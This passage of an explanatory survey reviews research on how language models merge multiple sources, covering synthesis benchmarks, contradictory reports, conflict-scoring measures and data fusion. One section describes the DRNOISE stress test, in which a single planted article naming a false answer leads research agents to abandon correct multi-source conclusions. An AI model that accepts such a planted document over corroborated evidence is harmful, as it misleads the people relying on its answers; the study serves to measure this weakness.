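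When the tools classified each article in another part of the study, all three correctly labelled the 18 substantial ones, so Codex could recognize the five that it did not cite in its synthesis. However, it also labelled 79% of the passing mentions as substantial, compared with 40% for Claude Code. Because Codex considered nearly every article important, it had little basis for deciding which ones to leave out.

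The reviewers disagreed about which synthesis was best, and reviewer B saw hardly any difference between them. But both rated every synthesis higher for accuracy than for insight. Al Kalbani and colleagues attribute part of this gap to their prompt, which required a source and page number for every claim and so discouraged interpretation. A strict faithfulness rule makes errors easier to find, but it may produce a text that summarizes each article without connecting the findings.

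The reviewers still found errors. One synthesis described a warm current of air as bringing cooler air. All three overstated the agreement among the articles, although the prompt included a warning against this. NotebookLM attributed a sentence to an article when it came from a referee's comment on the manuscript.

Another error would have passed a faithfulness check because it came from the source articles. One synthesis described the plume as warm and moist, as several of the articles do, but in the original definition the plume is warm, dry air above a moist layer. To notice the error, a checker would have to know which source to trust.

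This study covers one topic and three syntheses, so it can't establish which tool merges best. It does suggest that newer models can still leave out relevant sources even when they have all of them.

### Scores for newer models

There seem to be no published *DeepSynth-Eval* scores for models newer than GPT-5.2. *DRBench Pro* has more recent results, from October 2026, but its agents have to find their own sources. It contains 144 research requests with about 306 checklist items each, which a language model wrote from links between Wikipedia articles. The agents see only the request, and their report satisfies a checklist item if it covers the relationship between two linked subjects.

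The overall score for each request is the square root of breadth times depth. Breadth rewards covering many directions of research, and depth rewards following a chain of related facts. A report with 25% breadth and 64% depth would score 40%, less than their ordinary average of 44.5%. The table shows averages over all requests for five models, each using its own company's web search.

| Model | Overall | Breadth | Depth |
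|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.0% | 53.1% | 61.9% |
| Grok 4.5 | 51.0% | 49.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.8% | 43.1% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 36.5% | 31.1% | 44.1% |

These scores are higher than those in *DeepSynth-Eval*, but the tests use different items and scoring rules, so the difference does not show that merging has improved. *DRBench Pro* gives no credit for partly covered items and deducts no points for wrong ones. Its requests are also deliberately written without a list of what the report should contain, so leaving an item out may be a reasonable choice.

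The search system can matter as much as the model. Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.5% with its own web search and 47.9% in the researchers' framework, which used a different workflow and searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia, the source of the checklist. This difference of 11 percentage points is larger than the gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

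## Sources that contradict each other

A union has to entail both of its sources, so if they contradict each other, the union contradicts itself. *Revisiting Sentence Union Generation as a Testbed for Text Consolidation* gives an example from a collection of news sentences. One report of a shooting calls the victim, Zurana Horton, a "Brooklyn Mother of 13", and another calls her "a Brooklyn mother of 12". A union of the two would have to give her number of children as both exactly 13 and exactly 12.

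In strict logic, a contradiction entails every statement, so the definition of a union stops working when the sources contradict each other. The two reports together entail that the video of the shooting shows a football match, so the faithfulness test accepts any invention. The coverage tests fail for the same reason. The sentence "Horton died and did not die" entails both reports, and the reports together entail it, so it passes all three tests for a union without mentioning the children or the video.

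Everyday entailment rules out these results, since no reader would draw such conclusions, but it doesn't supply a correct union either. Readers take a number like this as an exact count, so "13" isn't a more specific version of "12" that the union should keep, even though a mother of 13 also has 12 children.

Annotators could skip contradictory pairs, but Hirsch and colleagues found no contradictions in a sample of 30 skipped pairs. This suggests that contradictions were rare in the collection, but the evidence is weak. If 5% of the skipped pairs were contradictory, a sample of 30 would still contain none about a fifth of the time.

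Treating each source as a claim that someone made can fix the definition. "One report gives 13" and "another report gives 12" can both be true, so their union contains no contradiction. A merge then has to cover what each source claims but doesn't have to assert that all of it is true.

### Four ways to merge 12 and 13

A writer merging these two reports has at least four options. In the table, coverage is how many of the two reports' claims the merged text states. A statement counts as faithful if at least one report supports it and neither contradicts it.

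| Approach | Merged text | Coverage | Faithful? | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report both | Horton had 13 children according to one report and 12 according to another. | 2 of 2 | Yes, as a statement about the reports | Leaving out a number, or crediting it to the wrong report |
| Choose one | Horton had 12 children. | 1 of 2 | No, because the other report contradicts it | Choosing the false number |
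| State only what is agreed | Horton had at least 12 children. | 0 of 2 | Yes | Stating anything that only one report supports |
| Give a range | Horton had 12 or 13 children. | 0 of 2 | Yes | Leaving out a reported number, or making the range too wide |

The range's coverage score is harsh, since the reader does learn both numbers. A judge who gives half credit for partial matches would probably give it 50%. The range is also the "s1 or s2" sentence that the strict definition of the intersection produces. That result was absurd for the supermarket fire, but here it is the most informative statement that both reports support. Ranges work less well for numbers that are far apart, because "between 12 and 20" suggests 15, which neither source gives, and they can't be used when the sources disagree about something non-numeric, such as the cause of a fire.

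Only the second approach requires knowing the truth. It also gets full marks from support checks that look for a single supporting source.

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, propose a measure that does register the other report. A model judge labels every document as supporting a claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. A claim is conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The first score, CS-C, is the share of an answer's claims that are conflicted. The second, CS-R, is the average over all claims of

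contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents).

Lower scores are better for both CS-C and CS-R. One document supports "Horton had 12 children" and one contradicts it, so its CS-C is 1 and its CS-R is 0.5. The sentence that reports both numbers should score 0 if the judge treats it as one claim, because each report supports half of it and partial support counts as support. But if the judge first splits it into "one report gives 13" and "another gives 12", it may label each half as conflicted, and the sentence then scores as badly as the one that gives only 12. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

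### What models do with conflicting texts

Models often choose one claim without telling the reader there was another. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) placed two conflicting answers in texts of about 1,000 words and asked models for a name. Almost every response gave one name without mentioning the other. The prompt asked for only the full name, which discourages comment, but responses still left most conflicts unmentioned without that instruction.

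When sources conflict, a summary that gives only one account can favor one party. In an example from *Attributable by Construction* (2026), a drug company blames an impurity on an outside solvent supplier, while government investigators trace it to the company's own plant in Ohio. A model's summary of the articles links the impurity to the supplier and leaves out the investigators' finding.

Asking models for balance may not help much. Liu and colleagues had three models write short reports on the subjects of 100 disputed questions, using web pages that disagreed. With a plain prompt, 51% of GPT-5.4-Mini's claims were conflicted, as were 53% of GPT-5.4-Nano's and 54% of Qwen3-32B's. With detailed instructions to hedge, attribute claims and point out conflicts, the figures were 50%, 51% and 56%. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the models largely ignored the instructions, or whether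 they followed them and the measure penalized the attributed claims.

*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a test from Google, avoids this problem by judging the whole answer. It has 458 questions, each with about nine real search results. Two annotators decided how the results for each question were related, and a third reviewed their decision. Each type of relation has its own expected kind of answer. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning on, gave the expected kind of answer with a plain prompt and when it had to identify the type of relation before answering.

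| Relation between the sources | Questions | Expected answer | Plain prompt | Type identified first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | A direct answer | 78.4% | 74.7% |
| Different answers that can all be true | 115 | One answer that combines them | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | 115 | A neutral account of the disagreement | 36.2% | 73.3% |
| Some sources outdated or false | 67 | The current or correct answer | 74.2% | 75.8% |

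With the plain prompt, Gemini presented only about a third of the real disagreements properly. In the rest, it gave only one view, or gave several and clearly favored one. It also expressed doubt when the sources agreed or when one was merely out of date. A support check would have found little wrong, since the search results supported 96.2% of its factual sentences.

Having the model identify the type first roughly doubled its score on disagreements, and telling it the correct type raised the score to 87.9%. So the model could write a balanced answer but often failed to recognize that it should. The best of the five models Cattan and colleagues tested on this step identified the type correctly for 65.3% of the questions. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

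### Reviews and trials that disagree

A summary of 27 film reviews can't report every opinion, and choosing one would be arbitrary, so a good summary should reflect the balance of opinion. In *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023) tested whether summaries do this, using reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, a website that publishes the share of critics who liked each film. They estimated with a program how positive each summary was, then compared the estimates with the critics' scores using R², which is 1 if the estimates predict the scores perfectly and 0 if they are no help.

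GPT-4 scored 0.81, summaries by the website's staff scored 0.70, and the other models scored between 0.16 and 0.61. GPT-4's summaries were about four times as long as the staff's, which may have made their sentiment easier to measure. GPT-4's prompt also named the film, so the model could have used information about the film's reception from its training data.

A second test makes that explanation more plausible. DeYoung and colleagues took films with mixed reviews and removed the positive reviews in steps of 10% until none were left, then did the same with the negative ones. The sentiment of the summaries should have changed in proportion, but the summaries tended to stay positive or negative until the mix had changed a great deal, and GPT-4's R² was only 0.46. Changing the order of the reviews also changed the sentiment of the summaries, although it affected GPT-4 less than most of the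 other models.

An average also doesn't show how much critics disagree. A film that every critic finds mediocre may have the same average as one that half of them love and half hate. DeYoung and colleagues write that a summary should convey the range of opinion as well as the average, but they measured only the average.

Their other test used medical reviews from Cochrane, an organization that combines the results of clinical trials. A program judged whether each summary reported a significant effect of the treatment, and the researchers compared its answer with the combined statistics. The two agreed for 68.6% of the summaries written by people and 64.0% of GPT-4's. But 65% to 69% of the Cochrane reviews had found no significant effect, so a program that always answered "no effect" would have done about as well. The test is therefore weak evidence of how accurately either people or GPT-4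 summarized the results.

A merged text sometimes should not reflect the balance of opinion in its sources. At scientific conferences, a senior reviewer reads the other reviews and the authors' replies, then writes a meta-review that supports a decision on the paper. Li, Lau and Hovy (2024), in *A Sentiment Consolidation Framework for Meta-Review Generation*, found that the decision differed from the majority of the reviewers' ratings for 23.7% of papers. They counted any rating of 5 or more as a vote to accept, so some of these papers may have had only lukewarm support. In other cases, the senior reviewer evidently weighed the arguments. For one paper, most of the reviewers' comments called the novelty low, but the senior reviewer accepted the authors' reply that their combination of methods was new.

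Li and colleagues also had GPT-4 predict how positive a meta-review would be about novelty, clarity and four other qualities. Given the relevant opinions from the reviews and replies, it was right 56% to 71% of the time, depending on which quality it was predicting. They then used such predictions as the standard for scoring generated meta-reviews. Because the predictions are often wrong, a model could lose points for reaching the same verdict as the human expert.

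### Choosing the true value

Database researchers have long worked on conflicts that do have a right answer, such as when several websites list different departure times for one flight. The simplest method is majority vote, and more advanced ones also estimate how reliable each source is. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (Kucuk, Paton and colleagues, 2026) compared four such methods with GPT-4o-mini. The scores are F1, out of 100.

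| Records | Sources | Majority vote | Best older method | GPT-4o-mini, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of books | 894 | 57.7 | 69.6 | 78.2 |
| Directors of films | 15 | 58.3 | 79.6 | 81.7 |
| Flight times and gates | 38 | 78.7 | 82.1 | 91.2 |

Majority vote does badly on books partly because it returns one value and a book can have several authors. Two sellers who list different authors may both be right, so a program has to tell which differences are conflicts. It also has to recognize that "J.R.R. Tolkien" and "John Ronald Reuel Tolkien" name the same person.

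The last column shows the best of 16 prompts for each collection, so it makes the model look better than it would with a typical prompt. All 16 prompts beat the best older method on flights, but only seven did on films. Results also varied between models. With the prompt that worked best for GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 33.6 on flights, mainly because it returned few of the correct values.

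GPT-4o-mini seems to have compared the sources rather than relied on its memory. When Kucuk and colleagues replaced the flight numbers with meaningless codes, its best score fell only from 91.2 to 90.5.

Choosing between sources is much riskier when one of them appears to answer the question directly. *DRNOISE* (2026) gives research agents 100 questions that they can answer only by combining records. One question is which supplier had a current safety certificate and delivered all three March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records lead to the right supplier, but no single document names it as the answer. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking article that named a different supplier.

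| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

Most of the new errors came from accepting the article's false answer. GPT-5.4 gave that answer to 80.4% of the questions it had answered correctly without the article. The agents searched less when the article was available, but in some cases they had already retrieved records that disproved it. Telling them to verify their answers reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

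The researchers wrote these false documents to conflict with the records, so the results don't show how often agents are misled on the open web. Cattan and colleagues found misinformation in the search results for only five of their 458 questions. But the failure is serious for merging, because the agents preferred a single direct statement to a conclusion that several sources supported together.

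### One account per event

Parallel accounts of the same events repeatedly raise a similar choice. The four Gospels all describe the last week of Jesus's life, and people have been merging them since at least the second century. Finger, Cortes and colleagues (2025) turned this merging task into a test in *Narrative Consolidation*, with a published chronology of 169 events and a merged text written by hand as the reference.

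Finger and colleagues' systems go through the chronology and copy one Gospel's account of each event. This guarantees the right order but drops any details the other accounts add, all of which are omissions by the definition of a union. Finger and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal result would combine the accounts, and leave that to a separate study.

Selection accuracy is the share of events for which a system picks the best account, meaning the one with the highest ROUGE-L score against the matching part of the reference. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. Selection accuracy was calculated for 88 events that more than one Gospel describes.

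| How the system picks an account | Selection accuracy | ROUGE-L for the whole text | BERTScore for the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The longest | 64.8% | 94.7 | 99.5 |
| The most central in a graph of all the accounts | 48.9% | 84.6 | 90.6 |
| At random | 37.2% | 81.3 | 93.2 |

The graph method beats random choice by nearly 12 points at choosing the right account, but by only about three points on ROUGE-L. On BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, it scores below random choice. One reason is that 72 of the 169 events have only one account, so every system copies the same text for them. For the other events, the accounts are similar, so even the wrong one matches much of the reference.

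Selection accuracy separates the systems better, but it doesn't measure missing details. A system that always picked the best account would score 100% and still omit everything the other Gospels add. The reference may not contain many of those details either. If copying the longest account scores 94.7, most of the reference must closely follow single accounts, much as one article was enough for most Multi-News summaries.

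Finger and colleagues chose the Gospels partly because they found no significant contradictions between them within this chronology. The accounts still differ in smaller ways. For example, the women who visit Jesus's tomb find one young man there in Mark and two men in Luke. A system that copies only one account gives the reader one number and omits the other. For news or court testimony, Finger and colleagues suggest preferring the most recent version or presenting conflicting versions side by side.

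### When to resolve a conflict

The case for resolving conflicts is strongest when one source is plainly wrong. In 2024, a search engine recommended adding glue to pizza sauce because of a joke on a forum. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) points out that this answer was faithful to its source. An answer that presented the joke and ordinary recipes as two schools of thought would have been little better.

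When sources disagree because one is outdated, including the dates often removes the contradiction. In an example from Cattan and colleagues, one page reports that 258 people had visited the International Space Station as of May 2022, and another reports 279 as of March 2024. Both statements are true, so a union can contain both. If a summary only has room for one, the reader usually wants the newer figure.

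Contradictions between undated claims are harder to resolve, and a fixed rule such as "trust the web page" or "trust the model" will often fail. In *ASTUTE RAG*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's internal knowledge with Google search results for about 1,000 questions. The two conflicted on 19.2% of the questions. The model was right in 47.4% of those conflicts and the search results in 52.6%.

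Judging an answer by how many sources support it can also lead to errors. Liu and colleagues told models which of their answers rested on conflicting documents and asked them to answer again, which often helped. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed only five of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. But in one case, a model abandoned the correct answer, that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, because several documents contradicted it.

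*Don't Pick a Winner* treats the decision as a matter of probability. The writer starts with how often sources of this kind are right, then adjusts for evidence about this particular claim:

odds that the source is right = prior odds × (chance of the evidence if it is right / chance of the evidence if it is wrong)

Suppose nine out of ten such sources are right, so the prior odds are 9 to 1. If a writer finds evidence that is three times as likely when the source is wrong as when it is right, such as an obvious error elsewhere in the article, the odds fall to 3 to 1. The source is still probably right, but the writer has a reason to mention the alternative.

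Disagreement is not evidence for either side. Yet the AdaCAD method relies more on a retrieved text the more that text disagrees with the model. On questions the model could answer correctly alone, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer for 70% of the false texts, compared with 20% for the same kind of model without the method.

The two sentences about Horton's children give no reason to prefer either number, so a merge should report both. A birth record or a correction by one of the newspapers would justify choosing. Even then, the writer can state the likelier number and mention the other, as in "Horton had 12 children, although one newspaper reported 13." This adds a few words, but the reader still has the right number if the choice is wrong.
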